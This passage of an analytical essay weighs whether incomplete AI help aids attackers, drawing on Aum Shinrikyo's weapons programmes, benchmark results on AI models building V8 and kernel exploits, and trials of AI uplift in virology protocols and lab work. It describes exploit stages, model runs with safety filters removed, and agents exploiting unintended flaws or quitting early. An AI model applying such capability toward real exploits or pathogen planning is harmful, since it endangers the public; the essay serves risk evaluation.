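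Olson writes that nobody reported an injury from any of the biological attacks, but that doctors may have missed some cases or attributed them to other causes. When the cult released anthrax material from its Tokyo headquarters in 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell, and some blamed it for nausea and vomiting. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records that officials who inspected the outside of the building found no other apparent danger to health. Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed with both organisms because it never had a dangerous strain of either.

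The chemical attacks also went badly by the cult's own standards. In June 1994, the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill three judges who were hearing a lawsuit against it. Fox News's report on Danzig's study says that the judges survived but that eight people in a nearby apartment building died when the wind shifted.

By the time of the Tokyo subway attack in March 1995, an accident had shut down the cult's main sarin plant, and the cult had failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers to help restart it. The bags that members left on five trains held impure sarin. Olson says the aim was to kill as many police officers as possible before a planned series of raids. Police were raiding the cult's buildings within 48 hours of the attack.

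The subway attack therefore failed to stop the raids, but it killed 13 people, according to police figures in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020). A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe illness, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The number of injured depends on who is counted. The police received 6,226 injury reports, while *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's security intelligence agency (PSIA), counts the more than 5,800 people who received benefit payments.

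Most victims' symptoms reportedly disappeared within a month. But among survivors who answered a questionnaire 14 years after the attack, 78% still reported that their eyes tired easily. Sugiyama and colleagues reached only about 12% of survivors over the ten years of their survey, and people with lasting symptoms may have been more willing to take part. Still, counting only deaths would leave out a great deal of harm.

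The subway attack is strong evidence that a badly executed chemical attack can kill, but much weaker evidence that someone who can complete only eight of ten steps is dangerous. Aum had a purpose-built plant with first-rate equipment and completed every step from making the sarin to releasing it, though it did some poorly.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme supports the sceptics. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from the programme's failure that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed. Bleek's account explains why help with one problem might have changed little. If the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded in growing the strain, it would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and its crude equipment would have made few other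 people ill.

Danzig explains the difference between the two programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right chemical training can "follow the recipe" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, an imperfect written protocol helps a trained chemist more than it helps a beginner in biology.

Both sides can also cite the cult's persistence. Danzig compares groups like Aum to people playing Russian roulette, who may hit many empty chambers before a loaded one. Bleek also warns that failed attacks may come before more successful ones. But the cult tried biological weapons for several years without success, and its attacks that killed many people used a different kind of weapon. Trial and error also exposed the cult to interruption. After the police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a land purchase,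 the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

Bleek thinks that Aum failed in biology as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the work, and that later groups may be more competent. The cult released tonnes of liquid that had not harmed a mouse, a failure of judgement that another protocol would not have fixed. It needed an adviser who would tell its leaders that their plan was not working. Mythos Preview often encouraged unworkable ideas, so it would probably have been a poor adviser.

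## How hard it is to turn a crash into a working exploit

A model's unfinished work helps a skilled person more if the missing steps are minor than if they are the main difficulty. Software exploits are a good way to study this because a computer can check most stages automatically and researchers can repeat the same attack hundreds of times.

### From faulty code to control

A running program keeps its data and instructions at numbered positions in the computer's memory. Many serious flaws let an outsider's input make the program read or change memory it should leave alone. To turn such a flaw into control of Chrome's V8 engine, an attacker usually has to get through five stages, which match the tiers of Lee and Brumley's ladder.

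The attacker first needs an input that makes the program run the faulty code and creates the exact conditions in which that code misbehaves. The program often crashes at this point because it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, and the operating system shuts it down. Lee and Brumley point out that a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, can get this far. Going beyond a crash takes a detailed understanding of how the program arranges its memory.

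In the third stage, the attacker turns the accident into a reliable ability, such as reading a chosen piece of memory or setting it to a chosen value. This control is limited at first because V8 puts a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's objects. In the fourth stage, the attacker gets past that barrier. This is harder because the computer loads parts of the program at different positions each time, so the attacker also has to find them. In the last stage, the attacker makes the program run instructions the attacker has chosen.

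An attacker who completes the final stage still does not control the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare that stage to taking over one browser tab, and a real browser has another barrier between its tabs and the rest of the machine. Complete success on a V8 test is therefore only partial progress towards many attacks.

Some dangerous flaws can also be triggered without causing a crash. A flaw in V8's JavaScript compiler may make it produce wrong instructions without visibly failing. Lee and Brumley found that these flaws rarely caused crashes, so an agent's failure to cause a crash doesn't show that a flaw is harmless.

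### Nine models and 41 flaws

For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, with its normal defences switched on. Each run began with the source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, but no example input that triggers the flaw. A model had three runs at each flaw and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action, such as running a command. They limited turns instead of time or money so that models from slow or expensive providers would not be at a disadvantage.

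Grading software checked each run for 16 capabilities. To test whether an agent could read memory, for example, the software hid a random number and checked whether the agent's code could return it. It rearranged the memory between rounds and gave credit only if the code worked in all three. Under this rule, 429 submissions failed because they relied on something being at a fixed position.

The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage at least once in its three runs.

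| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Past the barrier | Ran chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
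| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch made the faulty code easy to reach, and nearly every model reached it on nearly every flaw. The models differed in how much further they got. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws and gained limited control on 12, but never got past the barrier. GPT-5.5 was the only public model that got past it. On one flaw, it also made the program jump to an address chosen by the grader, one capability short of running its own code. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 flaws.

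A test that counted only crashes would have hidden most of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview led by 37 flaws to 27 on crashes, but by 18 to none at the final stage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem with the tests people first used to compare the two models. Both scored close to the maximum on many of those tests, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

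### Where the models lost ground

A transition rate is the share of attempts reaching one stage that also reach the next. The rates below are based on the counts in the previous table and count each flaw as one attempt. They are approximate because an agent can occasionally earn credit for a later stage without triggering the flaw in the way the grader checks for.

| Transition | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
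|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code to trigger | 59% | 66% | 90% |
| Trigger to limited control | 50% | 48% | 95% |
| Limited control to past the barrier | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| Past the barrier to chosen code | no attempts | 0% | 86% |

The barrier was clearly the main obstacle for the stronger public models. The four weakest models mostly stopped a stage earlier, after triggering a flaw but before gaining any control.

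Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview had no such boundary, with a transition rate at the barrier of almost 1. However, their figure covers only the 21 flaws where the model got past the barrier. Including all 35 flaws where it gained limited control lowers the rate to 60%, the lowest of its four transition rates. Counting runs instead of flaws lowers it further, since 99 runs gained limited control and only 41 got past the barrier. This stage was therefore the hardest for the strongest model too, although that model got past it far more often than the others did.

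These results support the sceptics' claim that most of the difficulty comes after the crash. If Opus 4.7 had triggered all 41 flaws instead of 24, that alone would not have given it a single working exploit. Two later results also suggest that the stages need different skills. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes training models specifically on exploit development, which could take a model from reproducing a flaw to limited control, but getting past the barrier remained unsolved.

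A hard stage can still be cheap, though. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 a run, or about $25,000 for all 123 runs. It exploited 18 flaws to run code of its choosing, at a cost of roughly $1,400 per flaw including failed runs, well below Google's $10,000 prize.

### Limited by reasoning or by budget

A model may stop short of a working exploit because it cannot work out the next step or because it runs out of turns. An attacker can solve the second problem by paying for more turns, so it matters which of the two stopped the public models.

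Lee and Brumley think the runs that stalled at the barrier were limited by reasoning. They argue that if the turn limit had been the cause, most of these runs would have used all 300 turns, but they ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. Mythos Preview also succeeded with the same tools and number of turns, so the task was possible within the limit.

Both observations are weaker evidence than they seem. A task that takes one model 300 turns might take another 600. Unspent turns also don't prove that a model had reached its limit, because Kang, Gwon and Park found on the same benchmark that a model can quit while it could still make progress. Lee and Brumley's main test also gave the models no help managing a long record of past work.

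Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain limited control and 206 to get past the barrier, counting only the runs that reached each stage. These averages do not show what they also say, that a larger budget would not help much because each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. If the public models had needed only somewhat more turns than Mythos Preview, a moderately larger budget might have been enough for some of them.

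Giving models more time provides better evidence. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) let two models work for up to six hours on each task instead of the usual two. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and gained almost nothing after that. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. This supports Lee and Brumley's view of the weaker models. It also means a short time limit understates a strong model's ability more than a weak one's.

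Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended a run very early after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of its two hours and solved seven tasks, fewer than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Not all of the flaws can be exploited, so it may have been right to stop in some cases, but its low score probably reflects stopping early as well as a lack of skill.

### What automated coaching changed

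Lee and Brumley repeated their experiment with automated coaching. If a model went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, the software prompted it to submit what it had. After three-quarters of the turns, the software prompted the model to focus on the best result still within reach. If the model stopped early, the software prompted it to continue.

GPT-5.5 improved from 13 flaws to 22 at the limited-control stage, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Gemini's coached runs had about three times as many connection failures, which ended them early, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop. Opus 4.7 stayed at 12 but got past the barrier on one flaw. Mythos Preview got past the barrier on 27 flaws, up from 21, but ran chosen code on 16, down from 18. Cheng and colleagues report that it ran chosen code on 21 different flaws across the two sets of runs. With only three runs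 per flaw in each set, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance.

This coaching is a poor substitute for an expert finishing the work, because the messages contained no technical advice and the software that sent them did not examine the model's reasoning. An expert could read the unfinished exploit, notice a false assumption and suggest another approach. Part of GPT-5.5's improvement may also come from submitting work it would otherwise have left unsubmitted, which would have earned no credit. Coaching did not help GPT-5.5 get past the barrier, which it did on one flaw with coaching and two without.

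Changing the software around the model had a similar effect at lower cost. When GPT-5.5 worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it gained limited control on 20 flaws at an average of $10 a run, compared with $51 in the main test. It also ran code of its choosing on one flaw, where it had reached every capability except that one without Codex. Changing tools turned a partial result into a complete one, as people who worry about partial progress would expect, but on only one of the 41 flaws.

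### Starting from a known trigger

ExploitGym tests the later stages more directly, because the agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and only has to exploit it. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary applications and software libraries, 185 V8, and 193 the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences and gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours.

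Agents often captured the flag, a secret string, without using the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore counted all captured flags and, separately, the successes that used the intended flaw. They then repeated those successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured by any route | Successes through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
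| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured a flag on 25% of the tasks and succeeded through the intended flaw on 17%. When it used another flaw, it had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases, it decided that the intended flaw was a dead end and searched the program for a new one. The 17% figure is the better guide to whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but the 25% figure is closer to what an attacker who only wants to get in could do. An agent that fails to finish the assigned exploit may therefore still be dangerous.

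Neither percentage measures how often a competent attacker could turn a trigger into an exploit, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. In its two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, about two-thirds of the 239 solved across all the agents' runs, including the six-hour ones. Its success rate on the exploitable flaws must therefore be higher than 17%, but we can't tell by how much.

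With the standard defences on, about seven in ten of Mythos Preview's exploits failed, as did every exploit by the four weakest models. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the target's defences rather than the flaw. An unfinished exploit is closer to causing harm on a machine without those defences than on an up-to-date browser.

An agent may need little to start building an exploit. In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that crashed only a developer version of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent found the cause of the error, then found a related input that read memory it should not have, and built on that until it could run its own code. It could no longer do so when Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on. A security team might have dismissed the flaw if it saw only the original error, or overestimated the danger to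 real browsers if it saw only the finished exploit.

### Results since May 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs code of its choice in at least one of five attempts, so Astra must have done this for all 41 flaws. A few months earlier, no public model had done it for any flaw in Lee and Brumley's main test.

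OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about old V8 flaws in training. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on this test, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%.

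GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench and 5.5% on the newer test, but the drop does not show how much it had memorised. The original score includes credit for intermediate stages, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as how often a model ran code of its choosing. The newer flaws may also be harder. Comparing the two models on the newer test is more informative, and Astra scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on it.

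On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. The runs that Wang and colleagues reported in May had together solved 27% of the tasks, so many of the flaws that no agent exploited in those runs were exploitable. The comparison is approximate because the set of tasks has changed slightly; Anthropic used a version with 869 tasks to test Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic also ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench 410 times, half of them with coaching, and the model executed arbitrary code in 222 of those runs. It averaged 11.80 of the 16 capabilities per run without coaching and 12.61 with it. Anthropic's tests on Firefox and other open-source software point to similar gains in exploit development.

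Crashes have also outnumbered exploits on other software. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 kernel flaws that Anthropic tested and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took 5.7 hours.

V8's barrier was the main obstacle for the public models of May 2026, and it stopped them. By September, the strongest models could get past it on most of the same flaws. The earlier partial results showed where those particular models got stuck, but did not show that later models would fail there too.

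### What the benchmarks leave out

Lee and Brumley warn against treating ExploitBench scores as the success rate of real attacks. Their grader checks that an exploit works repeatedly, but always on the same known version of V8. A real attacker may not know which version the victim uses, and the victim's memory may be laid out in ways the attacker did not expect. ExploitGym has the same limitation, because its agents receive the exact program they will attack and can reset it after a failed attempt.

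The benchmarks also stop once the agent proves it can run code. A real attacker would usually need that code to do something useful and avoid security software, and often to keep access after the victim restarts the program. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can evade detection.

Other tests cover some of the missing work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that Astra averaged 59% on long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences were smaller on individual challenges, where both models already did well, which suggests that much of the recent progress has been in joining steps together.

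The benchmark results also come from models with their safeguards reduced or removed. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters and used their ordinary instructions, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases. In the rest, the model made no progress towards an exploit. A user who gets around the filters would have more of the measured ability than most people using the public product.

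Neither benchmark includes a human expert who starts from the model's partial result. Wang and colleagues write that sophisticated attackers could turn an agent's partial work into a complete exploit, but they did not test this. In ExploitBench's main test, Mythos Preview gained limited control on 14 flaws without getting past the barrier. Those partial exploits would be suitable for testing the claim, but Lee and Brumley did not measure how long a V8 specialist would need to finish them, or how much longer the same specialist would take starting from only the patch.

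Experts' predictions are not a reliable substitute for that measurement. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for one V8 flaw had privately discussed a more dependable way to attack it but rejected it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried it out. Lee and Brumley describe other cases in which the model eventually got much more from a flaw than experienced researchers had expected. A specialist who judges a half-finished exploit impractical to complete could be wrong in the same way.

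## Whether help that falls short of success matters in biology

An agent can run a half-finished exploit and find out within seconds what went wrong. In a laboratory, cells take days to grow, and a beginner whose cells have died may not know which step killed them. So it is less obvious in biology than in hacking that someone who gets further, or starts from a better but flawed plan, is closer to success.

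Researchers have looked for evidence in two ways. Some had beginners do laboratory work with and without AI models. Others asked trained biologists to write plans with a model's help, then counted the errors in those plans.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory study is the randomised trial with novices that The Economist described. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks.

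A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

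Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who finished cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which they call the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table also shows how many people reached each task's milestone, an intermediate result defined in advance.

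| Task | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with models | Finished, internet only | Finished, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Core sequence | none set | none set | 6.6% | 5.2% |

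None of the differences in task completion was statistically significant across all participants, though cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and did not correct for the chance that one would look significant by luck. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens the protection of random assignment.

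In the virus production row, 14 people in the model group finished the task but only 10 reached its milestone. The milestone and the final test measured different properties of the samples, so someone could miss the milestone and still pass the test. A missed milestone therefore doesn't always mean that someone is far from finishing.

### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than either set of figures implied, and only nine people finished it.

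Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their study would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 400 people in each group.

The observed ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The result rules out the very large effects some people feared, but it is poor evidence that mid-2025 models made no difference.

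Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's skill, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated increase in success with AI models is 1.4-fold, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

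The second estimate is above 1, even though the people with models finished the core sequence slightly less often, because they did better on other tasks. Counting those tasks is reasonable if AI models help about equally with every task, but it could mislead if one of the three core tasks was unusual.

Hong and colleagues committed to the core sequence comparison, the task-by-task comparisons and the milestones before they knew who was in which group, but they added the pooled estimate afterwards. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can unintentionally pick one that shows an effect. The alternatives Hong and colleagues tried gave similar pooled figures, which is some reassurance.

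### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. They present this analysis as exploratory. The model group was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because the 22 steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts towards the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at later steps. Some steps are also modest, such as the first step of each task, which is just starting it.

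For each task, Hong and colleagues then estimated a single odds ratio, defined by

odds of reaching a given step with models = odds ratio × odds of reaching it without them.

The posterior probability (the probability given the data) that this ratio was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. A ratio above 1 means that the models helped people get further, even if only slightly. At the lower end, there is still about a one in five chance that the models made no difference or held people back.

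The formula also applies the same ratio to every step of a task. Sceptics dispute much the same assumption, since they expect a lead on the easy steps to shrink at the hard ones. In molecular cloning, the lead did vanish at the end.

People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. In the model group, 14 of the 53 people who finished cell culture went on to finish virus production (26%), compared with 9 of 42 (21%) in the internet group. So roughly half of the model group's lead in virus production came from more people finishing cell culture.

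The group with models then lost its advantage at molecular cloning. Only 4 of the 14 people who produced virus with the help of models had also finished cloning, compared with 5 of the 9 who produced it without models. These numbers are tiny, but the participants' conversations suggest a reason. Models could give step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

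This looks like the bottleneck that sceptics describe, though it may be easier to remove than a lack of manual skill. Cloning involves work on a computer as well as at a bench, and the models of mid-2025 were weak at it. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

Half of the model group had finished cell culture by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach the same point. Because the trial stopped after eight weeks, part of the difference in success reflects a difference in speed. An attacker with no deadline might have learned the task with or without the model, which would then have saved them two weeks. But with more time, people stuck halfway through a later task might have finished it. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, but the trial ended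 too soon to test this.

### What each side can take from the trial

Several findings besides the main result fit the sceptics' argument that laboratory skill is hard to pass on in text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to think them less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture.

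But the internet group's results count against that argument. More than half of these beginners learned cell culture without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five finished the whole core sequence. Free videos seem to provide some of the hands-on knowledge whose absence was supposed to keep novices out. If so, the lack of such knowledge is a weaker barrier than sceptics claim, though the AI models did not lower it.

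These results may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials or set anything up, and could send cloning samples away and get sequencing results within a day. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one process, so the nine who finished the core sequence had not shown that they could make a virus from scratch. But they had to work alone, without asking anyone for help or studying outside the sessions, and an attacker need not accept those limits. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

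### Much larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on biology tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten novices had no scientific background and answered several sets of questions, with and without models. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task. Some tasks took up to 13 hours.

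Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. One of the longer tasks may have understated the benefit of the models, because everyone doing it received the published paper it was based on.

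The entire range for the computer tasks lies just above the range for a typical laboratory task, which ended at 2.62. The two studies used different people and different measures, so the gap does not show how much manual skill matters. Part of it may come from what counts as success. A novice can finish a written question by copying a correct answer from a model, but in a laboratory they would still have to carry out the procedure.

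Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The novices evidently failed to use some of the models' good advice, either because they didn't ask for it or because they didn't trust it. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it will help a beginner. Beginners could also gain more from the same model by learning to use it better.

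### Better protocols with fatal errors

For people with more training, the main evidence is Anthropic's virology protocol trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve biologists used that model, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six used only the internet.

Anthropic had also given the models two long virology tasks to do by themselves, which graders scored from 0 to 1. The table includes the two later models that Anthropic tested on the same tasks.

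| Model | First virology task | Second virology task | Average critical failures in protocols written with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | not among the listed tests |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | not among the listed tests |

A plan that scores 0.94 may still be far from usable, because the missing 6% could include something essential. The protocol trial comes closer to testing whether one document gets every essential step right, which is what matters to an attacker. No participant produced such a document, and all but two had at least four critical failures.

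The two measures also show different amounts of progress between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The scores on the virology tasks rose by only 0.02 and 0.03, while critical failures fell by about a third.

But the fall in critical failures may be partly luck. In an earlier round, ten biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped them. If that scheduling difference can shift the average by a whole failure, a drop of 2.3 between groups of ten and twelve people is encouraging for the model but not conclusive.

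Suppose the drop was real. If all 18 checks for critical failures were equally difficult and independent, the chance that a protocol would pass every one would be

(1 − average failures / 18)¹⁸.

The chance of a flawless protocol would be about 0.03% with an average of 6.6 failures and about 0.7% with 4.3. The newer model would have made a flawless protocol more than 20 times as likely, but the chance would still be below 1%. At an average of 1.8 failures, the level Anthropic treats as notable, it would be 15%. A sceptic could fairly call the change from 6.6 to 4.3 irrelevant to someone who needs a perfect protocol now, while someone worried about the next model could point out that it covers nearly half the distance to Anthropic's notable level. These figures assume that the checks are equally difficult. They surely aren't, and if nearly everyone fails the same few, a flawless protocol is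 even less likely than estimated here.

Even a flawless protocol would still have to be carried out in a laboratory. Anthropic chose a virus that is difficult to produce "even in expert hands", and none of the participants had to produce it. The Active Site trial shows how large the gap between having instructions and carrying them out can be for beginners, most of whom failed at simplified tasks in a laboratory that someone else had set up. Biologists with doctorates would presumably do better, but the protocol trial did not measure by how much.

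Counting critical failures can also make a protocol look more hopeless than it is, because each one guarantees failure only if the person follows the instructions to the end without changing anything. In practice, the person often notices a mistake when the cells die or a test comes back wrong, and can try something else before going on. In the Active Site trial, the people who finished cloning or virus production needed a median of two attempts. But most participants never finished either task, and a chance to try again helps much less if someone can't work out what went wrong.

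### Results since April 2026

In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking five teams of three to plan a biological catastrophe with its help. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI models. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high help with most stages of the plan. It helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, the stages at which sceptics expect attackers to fail. Anthropic then examined the plans more closely and found that all five still had critical gaps.

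A more worrying result came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

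Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But there were only six teams, and if all of them had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the model having made the teams equal, but it is not evidence that the non-specialists were better, and such a small trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for specialists.

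In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they could not have done the task without the model.

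Both exercises, like the protocol trial, ended with a written plan. They suggest that trained biologists can now use a model to write competently outside their own field, which would be a real help to an attacker held back by a lack of knowledge.

The same month, Anthropic had some of its science fellows try to design a dangerous biological agent with Mythos 5.1. The model contributed a great deal to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the protocols and the practical arrangements. The biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, the same as Mythos Preview had received in April. Those who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no better, and in some cases worse.

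By these measures, progress on weapons planning was slow between April and September, even as models improved quickly in other fields. Anthropic has since released a stronger model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September results are already one version behind. The laboratory evidence is much older, because participants in the Active Site trial used models from the summer of 2025. Better models could have changed the trial's result, particularly for cloning.

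### Who could repair a flawed plan

Since the plans keep coming out flawed, much of the risk depends on who could correct them. Anthropic's experts rate the feasibility of a plan from 0 to 3. A 1 means that it has significant gaps that would take substantial outside expertise to close, and a 2 means that only narrow gaps remain. As the ratings of Mythos Preview showed, even a narrow gap can take outside expertise to close, because the one thing a plan lacks may be something very few people know how to do.

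Sceptics find it reassuring that closing the remaining gaps takes expertise, because a person who has that expertise has little need of the model. The counterargument is that such people exist. Anthropic writes that credible routes to catastrophic harm are "accessible to experts", and it found more than a dozen specialists for its tests. A well-funded group might recruit one for the last difficult part of a project even if it could not find enough to do the whole thing.

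The reply is strongest for governments and other organisations that can hire openly. For a terrorist group, finding a specialist who is willing to help and will keep quiet may be harder than any step in the protocol. One specialist is not always enough, either. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though a trained virologist led it.

Many people have more scientific training than a beginner but less than a specialist, and what they could do depends largely on the kind of errors that remain in a plan. Suppose a plan has k fatal errors and a reader has the same chance, c, of catching and correcting each one. The chance of repairing the whole plan is then cᵏ.

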